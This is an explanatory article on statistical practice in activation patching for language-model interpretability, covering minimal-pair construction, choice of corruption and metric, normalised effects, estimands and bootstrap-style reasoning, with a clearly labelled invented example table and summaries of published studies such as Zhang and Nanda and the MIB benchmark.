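# Statistical practice in activation patching: minimal pairs, filtering to correct cases, and bootstrap intervals

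## What activation patching measures

Activation patching is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. An experimenter runs a language model on one prompt, copies part of its internal state into a run on a closely matched prompt, and measures how much the output changes. A large change is evidence that the copied part carries information the output depends on. Other names for the technique or close variants of it include causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation.

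Most published results are averages over many prompt pairs. The reliability of such an average depends on which pairs it includes and how much the effect varies between them.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 1 to every logit leaves them unchanged.

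Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers that initially encodes the token and its position in the text, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to each vector, so at any depth the vector equals the original plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

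Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) add to the residual stream. In models of this type, an attention head moves information only from earlier tokens' streams to later ones. An MLP processes each token's stream separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the last token's stream into the logits for the next token. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a standard test model, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

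An activation is any intermediate value in this process, such as the output of one head at one token, the output of an MLP, or the whole residual stream at a given layer and token. Experimenters can patch any of these.

### Three runs on one pair of prompts

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains the procedure with two prompts. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", with the answer "Paris". The corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", with the answer "Rome". Here, "corrupted" means only that the prompt calls for a different answer.

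In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt and the experimenter stores its activations. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt and the experimenter records the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". The patched run repeats the corrupted run up to a chosen place, such as the output of one attention head at the last token, where the experimenter replaces the value with the one stored from the clean run. The model then computes all later layers from the altered state, and the experimenter records the same two logits.

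A patch can change everything downstream of it, so activation patching measures a component's influence along every path, including paths through other heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching, which limits the patch's effect to chosen paths.

Some patching results follow from the model's architecture alone. Both prompts open with "The", and later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so the activations at that token are identical in the two runs and patching them changes nothing. Patching the whole residual stream at the last token after the last layer fully restores the clean output, because the logits for the next token depend on nothing else. The interesting results come from patching at places where the architecture doesn't determine the outcome.

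### The effect formulas

Write $r$ for the clean prompt's answer ("Paris") and $r'$ for the corrupted prompt's answer ("Rome"). The logit difference in any run is

$$LD = \text{logit}(r) - \text{logit}(r').$$

The logit difference is positive when the model favours "Paris" over "Rome" and negative when it favours "Rome". Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a difference of $d$ makes "Paris" $e^d$ times as probable as "Rome". Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". Over 100,000 examples, the mean logit difference between the right and wrong names was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the model favoured the right name 99.3% of the time.

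Three runs give three logit differences, and from these come the quantities that patching studies report:

$$\text{patching effect} = LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}$$

$$\text{total effect} = LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}$$

$$\text{normalised effect} = \frac{\text{patching effect}}{\text{total effect}}$$

The total effect is the gap in output produced by swapping one whole prompt for the other. The normalised effect is the share of that gap that the patch closes, where 0 means no change from the corrupted run and 1 means complete restoration. The result usually falls between 0 and 1, but patching a head that works against the right answer can give a negative value. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) uses the same formula outside language tasks, on a transformer that predicts the rank of a curve, a whole number that matters in number theory. The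 clean input is a rank-0 curve and the corrupted input is a rank-1 curve.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a reason to measure logits even though probabilities are easier to read. Because the residual stream is a sum, a component that adds a vector to it adds a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference, whatever the other components are doing. The component's effect on a probability depends heavily on the starting point. Adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point in one case and by 40 in another. Taking a difference also removes influences that the two answers share. For example, a head that promotes city names in general raises the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" together and leaves the difference unchanged.

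The logit difference can rise even when a patch hasn't restored "Paris", as Heimersheim and Nanda also point out. In the corrupted run the model usually gives "Rome" a high logit, so a patch that merely damages the computation tends to lower that logit and raise the difference. Looking at the two logits separately helps to distinguish this from a recovery of "Paris".

### Denoising and noising

The procedure above, called denoising, puts clean activations into the corrupted run. Researchers can also do the reverse, called noising, by running the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and inserting an activation from the Colosseum run. The effect of noising is normally negative and equals the logit difference after the patch minus the clean logit difference.

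If the logit difference were a plain sum of separate contributions, denoising a component would add exactly as much as noising it takes away. Real networks also combine signals in ways that break this symmetry, which Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with a toy circuit. Suppose component C produces the right answer only when components A and B both supply the clean signal. Denoising A alone then leaves the output unchanged because B is still corrupted, while noising A alone breaks the answer. If C instead needs the clean signal from only one of them, denoising A restores the answer, but noising A has no effect because B still supplies the signal.

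Arrangements like the either-or circuit occur in trained models. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over copying the right name when researchers disable the heads that normally do it. Noising the normal heads therefore understates their part in the task.

Denoising tests whether restoring a clean activation is enough to bring back the clean answer, while noising tests whether the model can keep the clean answer without that activation. A component can have a denoising effect near zero and still be indispensable. In the circuit that needs both inputs, for example, restoring A alone doesn't recover the answer, even though the circuit fails without A. A small average effect in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a component is irrelevant.

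### Where the method comes from

Activation patching grew out of causal mediation analysis, a set of statistical methods for splitting a treatment's effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. In a standard example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The analyst wants to know how much of the outcome is due to the aspirin.

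*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treated neurons and attention heads as mediators. In its running example, the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1% after the prompt "The nurse said that". When "man" replaced "nurse", the probabilities were 2.4% and 31.5%. The paper defined the total effect as the proportional change in the ratio of "he" to "she". To measure the indirect effect, it kept "nurse" in the prompt and set a neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man", which is the same as a patched run apart from the choice of metric.

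In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used the clean, corrupted and restored runs to search for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, rather than by using a second sentence. They then restored one clean state at a time and measured the probability of the right answer, a method they called causal tracing. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state at the subject's last token, in layer 15, raised it by 8.7 points.

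### Ten invented pairs

The following table shows invented results for denoising one attention head on ten pairs of prompts. The pairs come from five templates, A to E, which are sentence frames with slots for names or places. Real datasets are often built this way. Wang and colleagues, for example, generated theirs from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random.

| Pair | Template | Clean LD | Corrupted LD | Patched LD | Patching effect | Total effect | Normalised effect |
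|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3.0 | -3.0 | -2.4 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | A | 2.5 | -2.5 | -2.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.10 |
| 3 | B | 2.0 | -3.0 | -2.6 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 0.08 |
| 4 | B | 3.0 | -1.0 | -0.7 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 0.08 |
| 5 | C | 1.5 | -1.5 | -1.3 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.07 |
| 6 | C | 1.0 | -2.0 | -1.9 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.03 |
| 7 | D | 0.5 | -0.5 | -0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| 8 | D | -0.5 | -1.5 | -1.6 | -0.1 | 1.0 | -0.10 |
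| 9 | E | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 10 | E | -0.5 | -0.7 | -0.8 | -0.1 | 0.2 | -0.50 |
| Mean | | 1.35 | -1.52 | -1.33 | 0.19 | 2.87 | -0.01 |

For pair 1, the patch moves the logit difference from -3.0 to -2.4, an effect of 0.6 out of a possible 6.0. The mean effect across the ten pairs is 0.19. A shift of that size multiplies the odds in favour of the clean answer by about 1.2, and the patch doesn't change which answer has the higher logit in any of the pairs. Effects this small are common when a study patches one head at a time, because many components contribute to the logit difference.

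The mean of the last column is slightly negative even though the mean patching effect is positive. This is because pair 10 has a total effect of only 0.2, so its patching effect of -0.1 becomes a normalised effect of -0.50, which is larger in magnitude than the six positive values combined. Dividing the mean patching effect by the mean total effect instead gives 0.19/2.87, or about 0.07. A paper could report either number as "the average normalised effect", and the two differ in sign, so it has to state which one it reports.

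### What the average estimates

Running pair 1 again on the same model gives the same patching effect of 0.6, apart from rounding differences in the hardware, so the effect for that pair doesn't need to be estimated. In a medical trial, a patient who took drug A cannot also have taken drug B, so the analyst never sees the outcome under drug B. Vig and colleagues note that language models do not have this problem, because an experimenter can run the same sentence under any intervention and compare the results directly. Causal tracing with random noise is a partial exception, because each draw of noise gives a different corrupted run. Meng and colleagues repeated the process ten times for each text with fresh noise.

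The uncertainty in the mean of 0.19 comes from the choice of pairs, since another ten would have given a different mean. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much effects differ between inputs. Working in the noising direction on GPT-2 small, they computed the exact effect of every edge (a connection between two components) for each input. The standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean, and none of that spread was measurement error because the calculation was exact. The spread in the invented table is wider, with a standard deviation of 0.25 around a mean of 0.19.

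Méloux and colleagues conclude that a component's effect is a random variable. That is correct as long as one remembers where the randomness enters. For a given pair the effect is fixed, and it becomes random only when somebody draws the pair from a larger population. The quantity a study is after, its estimand, is the mean over that population:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,x') \sim \mathcal{D}}\big(\text{patching effect on } (x, x')\big)$$

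Here $x$ and $x'$ are the clean and corrupted prompts and $\mathcal{D}$ is the population of pairs. The sample mean of 0.19 estimates $\theta$. A researcher who cared only about these ten sentences could report 0.19 without an interval, but almost all researchers want to generalize beyond their sample, so they need to describe $\mathcal{D}$. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that patching supports no statement about the model's behaviour outside the distribution of prompts in the experiment.

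The pairs, the filter and the unit of sampling together determine the estimand. The pairs affect it through both the contrast between the two prompts and the mix of sentences. In the table, the mean effect is 0.55 for template A and -0.05 for templates D and E. If half of the population came from template A and the other four templates shared the rest equally, the same template means would give an overall mean of 0.325 instead of 0.19, with no change in the head and no error in the analysis.

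Filtering changes the population a result describes. Meng and colleagues used only statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, so their 8.7 points are evidence about how the model recalls facts it has, but not direct evidence about what happens when it guesses. In the invented table, the clean logit difference is negative for pairs 8 and 10, so the model gives the wrong answer a higher logit even on the clean prompt. Whether those two pairs belong in the average depends on the study's research question.

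The unit of sampling is whatever the researcher would draw again if the study were repeated. This could be new names in the same five templates, in which case the table holds ten draws, or it could be new templates. The effects in the table are similar within each template but differ widely between templates, so pair 2 adds little to what pair 1 showed about sentences in general. A researcher who wants to draw conclusions about sentences in general therefore has a sample of five.

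## How to build a minimal pair

In linguistics, a minimal pair is two expressions that differ in a single element, such as the words "pat" and "bat". Linguists who study grammar use pairs of sentences. "The cats annoy Tim" is acceptable English and "The cats annoys Tim" isn't. Only the verb ending differs, so it must be the reason.

Such pairs can also test a language model without extra training. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 pairs from 12 areas of English grammar and scores a model by how often it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. GPT-2 did so for 81.5% of the pairs, while individual human judges chose the acceptable sentence 88.6% of the time. Because a sentence's probability also depends on its length and on how common its words are, the two sentences in each pair had to match in length and differ in at most one vocabulary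 item. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) uses BLiMP alongside comparable collections for Chinese and German.

Activation patching also uses minimal pairs, but both prompts should be ordinary text, whereas a grammar test includes one sentence that is wrong on purpose. The two prompts should also have different correct next tokens. For example, "The cats" should be followed by a plural verb such as "annoy", and "The cat" by "annoys".

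### The construction, step by step

The first step in building a minimal pair is to name the variable to isolate, which in this example is whether the subject is singular or plural. The two prompts should differ only in the tokens that carry that variable. Replacing "cats" with "dog" would change the animal as well as the number, so a patching effect could come from a component that responds to the kind of animal.

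Both prompts should also have the same number of tokens, with matching words at matching positions. A patch normally copies the activation at one position into the same position of the other run. If the corrupted prompt has an extra token near the start, the clean activation for "is" may be copied onto the last fragment of a landmark's name, and the result is then weak evidence about either word. Counting words isn't enough, because models split rarer words into several tokens and don't all split them in the same way. The usual remedy is to restrict the fillers. Wang and colleagues used only names that are a single token in GPT-2 small. For *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) checked that each name was a single token in all the models they tested.

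The two answers must also begin with different tokens, since the logit difference is measured only at the next token. Some models split numbers into digits, so 62 and 67 both begin with the token "6", and the logit difference is zero in every run regardless of the patch.

It is best to use each prompt twice, once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. A model may favour "Paris" over "Rome" in every run, perhaps because "Paris" was more common in its training text. Such a constant preference cancels out in the patching effect, which is a difference between two runs. But it raises the clean logit difference in one role and lowers it in the other, so it can change which pairs the model appears to answer correctly.

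A patch can also introduce a preference of its own, which biases the measured effect. Suppose the clean information at some location shifts the output towards the clean answer by 0.4, and inserting any activation from another prompt there shifts it towards "Paris" by a further 0.3. The measured effect is then 0.7 when the Eiffel Tower prompt is the clean one and 0.1 when the Colosseum prompt is. Averaging over both roles gives 0.4, which removes the bias. Swapping roles doesn't correct for a patch that merely damages the computation, because damage lowers the corrupted prompt's own answer in either role.

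*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) creates this symmetry in each pair by filling one template twice, swapping the two names the second time. The difference logit(A) − logit(B) is then the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's on one prompt, and the reverse on the other.

A single sentence template can have quirks, so the prompts should vary in template, in the words that fill it, and in word order. In sentences about Mary and John, the correct name can come first or second, and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) labels these patterns ABB and BAB. If the correct name came first in every clean prompt, a head that tracks the first name would look the same as a head that tracks the answer.

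The last step is to read a sample of the pairs by hand. Warstadt and colleagues had 20 people judge five pairs from each of their sets, and they dropped two further sets because the judges disagreed too often with the intended answer. Their templates also produced some odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". They argue that this does no harm, because both members of the pair are equally implausible. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that the templates often give implausible meanings and little variety of structure. Both points seem right, since oddness that the two sentences share doesn't bias the contrast between them, but a result averaged over odd sentences may not hold for ordinary ones. For patching, it also helps to print the two lists of tokens side by side, because a misalignment is hard to see in the text.

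### The contrast defines the question

If a component gives the same output on both prompts, patching it replaces a value with itself, so the effect is exactly zero. Patching can therefore detect only components that respond to the difference between the prompts, and the choice of difference determines what the experiment tests.

Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" to show how the choice of pair affects which components patching can find. Patching from "The Louvre is in" varies the landmark, so it locates components that identify the landmark or look up facts about it. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" keeps the landmark and varies the language. Components that recall the fact may behave the same way in both runs, in which case patching will miss them. A pair in which one prompt ends in "the city of" and the other in "the country of" keeps both the landmark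 and the language, and tests which part of the model selects the attribute to recall. The Italian pair is the hardest of the three to align because a translation rarely has the same number of tokens as the original.

For the same reason, a null result doesn't show that a component is unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". A component that establishes that the answer should be a country is essential to both prompts, but patching between them won't reveal it.

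### Indirect object identification

Indirect object identification, a task from Wang and colleagues, has become a standard test case for these choices. The model has to name the person John gave a drink to. One of the two names in the prompt appears twice, and the right answer is the other one. The table shows several ways to alter the prompt, adapted from the lists in Heimersheim and Nanda and in Mueller and colleagues.

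| Change | Names in order | Answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean prompt) | Mary, John, John | Mary | Nothing |
| Swap the last name for the other name | Mary, John, Mary | John | The answer and its position |
| Exchange the names throughout | John, Mary, Mary | John | The answer, but not its position |
| Exchange the first two names only | John, Mary, John | Mary | The answer's position only |
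| Use two new names | Alice, Bob, Bob | Alice | The names, but not the pattern |
| Use three unrelated names | Alice, Bob, Carol | None | The names and the repetition |

Swapping the last name changes one token, leaves a valid example of the task, and meets all the requirements above. But the two prompts are identical up to that name, so patching activations at earlier positions has no effect. The experiment can show how the model uses the repeated name from that point on, but not how it stores "Mary" and "John" when they first appear. It also misses any component that detects only that some name has occurred twice, because both prompts repeat a name.

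Using three unrelated names removes these blind spots. The new prompt keeps the original grammar but contains neither of the original names and no repetition. However, it has no right answer, so the two prompts aren't a minimal pair in the strict sense, and an effect could come from components that handle the names, the repetition or the order. Wang and colleagues took replacement activations from prompts of this kind to remove all the information that helps with the task.

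The two designs also put the normalised effect on different scales. After a swap of the last name, the corrupted prompt is another example of the task with the opposite answer, so GPT-2 small's mean logit difference should go from 3.56 to about -3.56, a total effect of about 7.1. With three unrelated names chosen at random, nothing in the prompt favours Mary over John, so the corrupted logit difference should average about zero and the total effect about 3.6. A patching effect of 0.5 is 7% of the total in the first design and 14% in the second, so normalised effects from different designs aren't directly comparable.

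An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how much the choice of contrast can change the result for the same components. They studied four heads that detect the repeated name and signal four later heads, which steer the model away from that name. Replacing the detecting heads' outputs with those from sentences where the repeated name was in a different position lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the later heads did. When the source sentences had a different repeated name in the same position, the figure was below 8%. The detecting heads carry information about the repeated name's position, so a study that varied only the names could have concluded that they hardly matter.

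Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small prompt changes for exploring what each component tracks. To confirm a proposed circuit, a subset of components thought to carry out the task, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. The experimenter can then corrupt every component outside the circuit and check that the model still gives the right answer.

### Ruling out a copied answer

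In a simple pair, the clean activation may contain the clean answer. A patch can then succeed by copying the answer, without showing how the model worked it out. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs designed to rule this out. The task was to give the larger of two numbers, and the model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is open-weight.

Each pair uses three two-digit numbers, for example 99, 61 and 12. The model must find the maximum of 99 and 61 in the clean prompt and of 12 and 61 in the corrupted prompt, so the correct answers are 99 and 61. Only the first number changes, and every token keeps its position because the numbers have the same length. The usual score would compare the logits of the answers' first digits, "9" and "6", and a patch that merely reinserted the number 99 would raise that score.

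Hindupur and colleagues compared "1" with "6" instead. The digit "1" begins 12, the smaller and therefore wrong number in the corrupted prompt, and 12 doesn't appear in the clean prompt. Copying 99 across can't raise the logit for "1". That logit should rise if the patch carries the information that the first number is larger and the model then outputs whichever number comes first. In the example, the model did answer 12 after a patch at the first number. The researchers conclude that the model computes the position of the maximum and uses it to produce the answer. They ran the same sets of numbers with the maximum in first and in second place, so a general preference for one position couldn't explain the results.

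This design makes the score harder to interpret. Since 12 isn't the clean prompt's answer either, the clean run no longer marks full success, so a normalised effect of 1 doesn't have its usual meaning. Hindupur and colleagues treated the denominator only as a rough scale. The score can also rise because a patch lowers the logit of "6" without favouring "1", so they also reported a stricter measure, the share of patched runs in which the first digit of the smaller number had the highest logit of any token.

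Even that measure covers only the first digit. In one case, the clean numbers were 71 and 89 and the corrupted numbers were 71 and 52. The patched model answered 59, which counts as a success even though it combines the first digit of 52 with the last digit of 89. The researchers found that scoring the whole number gave very similar results for the main patches, which replaced only selected directions within an activation.

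Requiring different first digits also narrows the population. Of the 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers, 7,200 (about 90%) meet this requirement. The rest are pairs such as 62 and 67, where the comparison depends on the second digit, so the results are not direct evidence about how the model handles those pairs.

### When no aligned pair exists

Some prompts have no natural partner of the same length. For instance, a model's tokenizer may split one person's name into five tokens and every comparable name into two or three. Researchers can then use a few substitutes, all weaker than a matched prompt.

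Adding random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, as in causal tracing, requires no second prompt and keeps every token in the same position. Zhang and Nanda accept it as a fallback when two prompts can't be aligned. But a noised prompt has no answer of its own, so the experimenter has to choose the second token for the logit difference some other way. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still recover the right answer. Noise also produces inputs unlike anything in training, and Zhang and Nanda found that it can identify different components than token replacement does.

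Another option is to replace an activation with its average over a set of reference prompts, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. The choice of set therefore determines what information is removed, as the choice of corrupted prompt does. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, because an average over ordinary examples of the task would have preserved the fact that a name is repeated. They also averaged within each template, since the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. Alignment therefore matters only within the reference set. This method usually shows what breaks when information is missing, rather than what restores the answer, and the average may be a value that the model never produces on a real input. Setting the activation to zero is simpler, but zero is an arbitrary value for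 the later layers, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it.

For models that accept images, an experimenter can edit one object in a picture and leave the rest alone. Many of these models divide each picture into a fixed grid, so two pictures of the same size give the same number of tokens. However, the edit may leave visible traces. The image encoder also usually mixes information across the grid, so changing one object can alter the activations for the whole picture, including the tokens for the unchanged background.

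### Fixed pairs in the MIB benchmark

The choice of partner prompt affects the result so much that a fair comparison between methods must use the same partner prompts for each. Mueller and colleagues therefore give every prompt in their MIB benchmark a fixed set of altered prompts, which they call counterfactuals. The benchmark covers indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions.

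Indirect object identification has eight counterfactuals per prompt. Seven come from combining three changes: using new names, exchanging the first two names, and switching the last name to the other of the two. The eighth replaces the last name with a third, unrelated name, which removes the repetition and leaves no right answer. MIB uses the eighth to test methods that search for circuits. To test methods that search for a specific variable, it uses the second and third changes, separately and together. Exchanging the first two names changes only the answer's position, switching the last name changes both the answer and its position, and doing both changes only the answer. These versions can therefore distinguish a component that tracks the name from one that tracks its position in the sentence.

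The prompts come from 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places. Mueller and colleagues divided the templates and the words that fill them into separate groups for training, validation and testing, so a method that has only adapted to particular names will do worse on the test prompts.

The arithmetic counterfactuals need more care. In the paper's example, the original prompt asks for the sum of 27 and 64, which is 91. One counterfactual changes this to 21 plus 60, which is 81. The last digit of the answer stays the same, but the tens digit drops by one because there is no longer a 1 to carry. Other counterfactuals change a single digit of one number. These variations could help a method locate the carrying step separately from the digits, although the carry example has to change the last digit of both numbers.

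Changing one word in a multiple-choice question can also change whether the prompt agrees with common knowledge, so the pair differs in two ways. For example, an original question states that salmon meat is pink and asks for its colour. One counterfactual replaces salmon meat with a banana but keeps the colour pink, and another keeps the salmon but makes it yellow. Llama-3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, answered 92% of the original questions correctly, but only 70% and 72% of these two versions. It answered 96% correctly when both the object and the colour changed, so that a banana was yellow. These figures are rough because there were only 50 test questions, but the most likely explanation is that the altered statements contradict what the model has learned about bananas and salmon. For the science questions, Mueller and colleagues changed only the order or labels of the answer options,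 because the questions share no token-level template.

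## Experiments that change the pairs or the metric

A benchmark that fixes the pairs can't show how much the choice of pairs matters. To find out, researchers keep the model and task the same, change one part of the experiment and compare the results. Zhang and Nanda varied the metric, the number of layers patched at once and the method of corrupting the prompt in this way, in what they believed was the first systematic study of its kind.

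### Gaussian noise and token replacement

Meng and colleagues corrupted prompts with Gaussian noise and found that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its early and middle MLPs, at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda started from this finding and assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts. The prompts in each pair have equal length and different answers. One pair is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" (Paris) and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of" (Kyoto). GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of 49%.

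They corrupted the prompts in two ways. In token replacement, they swapped the subject for the one in the partner prompt, and used each prompt in a pair as both the clean and the corrupted prompt. In the other method, they added noise, as in causal tracing. With both methods, they restored the clean outputs of five adjacent MLP layers at the subject's last token, then moved this five-layer window through the model.

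The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with token replacement, whether measured by probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the noise peak was two to five times as high as the token-replacement peak. For the same model and type of fact, a researcher who used noise would therefore have reported a much sharper localisation than one who replaced tokens.

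Part of the peak also came from patching several layers together. Zhang and Nanda compared patching a window of layers at once with patching the same layers one at a time and adding up the effects. With the original settings (noise for the corruption and probability for the metric), patching the window gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, respectively. Patching single layers gave only a weak peak.

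Token replacement sometimes gives sharper results than noise. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, its peaks were up to four times as high as those from noise for addition and subtraction, but the two methods nearly agreed for multiplication. Results from one method therefore can't be converted to the other by a fixed factor.

### Changing different tokens

Zhang and Nanda patched every attention head in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task and averaged the effects over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean across all heads. The table shows the heads they detected using logit difference as the metric. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

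| Tokens changed | Method | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last name | Replacement | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Last name | Gaussian noise | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| First two names | Replacement | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| First two names | Gaussian noise | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |

Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 are the "name movers", which Wang and colleagues found to copy the right name to the output. Patching finds only one of these heads when the last name in the prompt is changed. It finds all three when the first two names are changed, but misses the heads that detect which name is repeated. In this task, which tokens changed mattered far more than whether the change used noise or another name.

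The corruption method mattered more in a task where GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Zhang and Nanda describe the heads found with noise and those found with token replacement as mostly disjoint. This slightly overstates the difference when the metric is logit difference, since three of the five helpful heads were the same under both methods. However, corrupting with noise also identified three harmful heads that token replacement didn't.

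### Why probability can miss a harmful head

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 push the model away from the right name. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the last name in the prompt and measured the probability of the right name instead of the logit difference, they no longer detected head 11.10.

In the corrupted run, the right name had an average probability of about 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. The threshold for a harmful head was two standard deviations below the mean effect over all heads, or 0.003 - 2 × 0.015 = -0.027. Patching a head therefore had to lower the probability by about nine-tenths for the head to count as harmful. Patching head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, or about three-quarters, so the head missed the threshold.

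With Gaussian noise, the right name kept a probability of 0.13, which had more room to fall, and both harmful heads crossed the threshold. Replacing all three names with unrelated ones reduced that probability to only 0.0005, and the probability metric detected neither head, while the logit difference still detected both. This limit applies to denoising. In noising, the probability starts at 0.48, so it has plenty of room to rise when a harmful head is removed.

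Measuring the effect in probability instead of logit difference also changes how much each pair counts. In the invented table, the patch raises the logit difference by 0.6 in pair 1 and by 0.3 in pair 4. If the two answers were the only possible ones, the probability of the clean answer would rise from 4.7% to 8.3% in pair 1 and from 26.9% to 33.2% in pair 4. The effect in probability is larger in pair 4, even though its effect in logits is half as large, because pair 4 starts closer to even odds.

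The metric can change where an effect seems to be strongest. In the factual recall experiments with token replacement, the summed effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the effect was larger at the last token by probability but larger at the middle tokens by logit difference.

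### The case for token replacement

Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement because they suspect that noise, unlike another ordinary prompt, disrupts the mechanism under study.

To test this, they looked at the name movers' attention, the weights that determine how much a head copies from each earlier token. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the right name an average weight of 0.58. After token replacement, the heads kept this pattern with the names' roles reversed. After noise, they split their attention almost evenly between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. That alone is weak evidence of a broken mechanism, since a working one might also split its attention evenly when nothing marks either name as repeated.

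Zhang and Nanda also restored the clean outputs of the four heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. This recovered the whole logit difference under token replacement (a normalised effect of 1.04) but only about half of it under noise (0.49), which suggests that the noise had also disturbed the name movers by other routes.

Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative and don't claim that results from noise are illusory. They tested only denoising, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives partial support from a different task, in which a sequence of tokens makes the model change language. Over 30 prompts, Gaussian noise and neutral replacement words gave similar results for patches to the residual stream in late layers but different results in early layers, where the noise disrupted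 the inputs to heads the mechanism depends on. The paper's claims about the mechanism's structure held under both types of corruption.

### How the ablation changes a circuit's score

The same sensitivity affects tests of whole circuits. To measure faithfulness, researchers usually disable everything outside the circuit and check how much of the model's performance remains. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices in such a test:

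- the size of the parts, such as heads or neurons
- whether to replace a part's whole output or only single connections
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- the direction of patching
- whether to patch the circuit or everything else

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

They then retested the circuit of Wang and colleagues for indirect object identification. The original test replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages at specific token positions, and the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Replacing single connections instead of whole outputs gave substantially higher scores, with a median well over 100% when the replacements were also specific to token positions. Using activations from individual prompts instead of averages lowered the score, as did patching at every token position.

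The score also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Wang and colleagues divided one average logit difference by another. When Miller and colleagues instead computed a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages, the score rose considerably, and some prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Pair 10 in the invented table has the same small-denominator problem, with the opposite sign.

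The choice of replacement value can also change the floor of the scale, which is the accuracy left when every activation is replaced. In one task, Pythia-2.8B, an open model, names an athlete's sport from three options. Replacing every activation with an average left 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport left 0%, because those activations carried a wrong answer. An accuracy of 20% would therefore be below the floor set by averages but well above the floor set by the other prompt.

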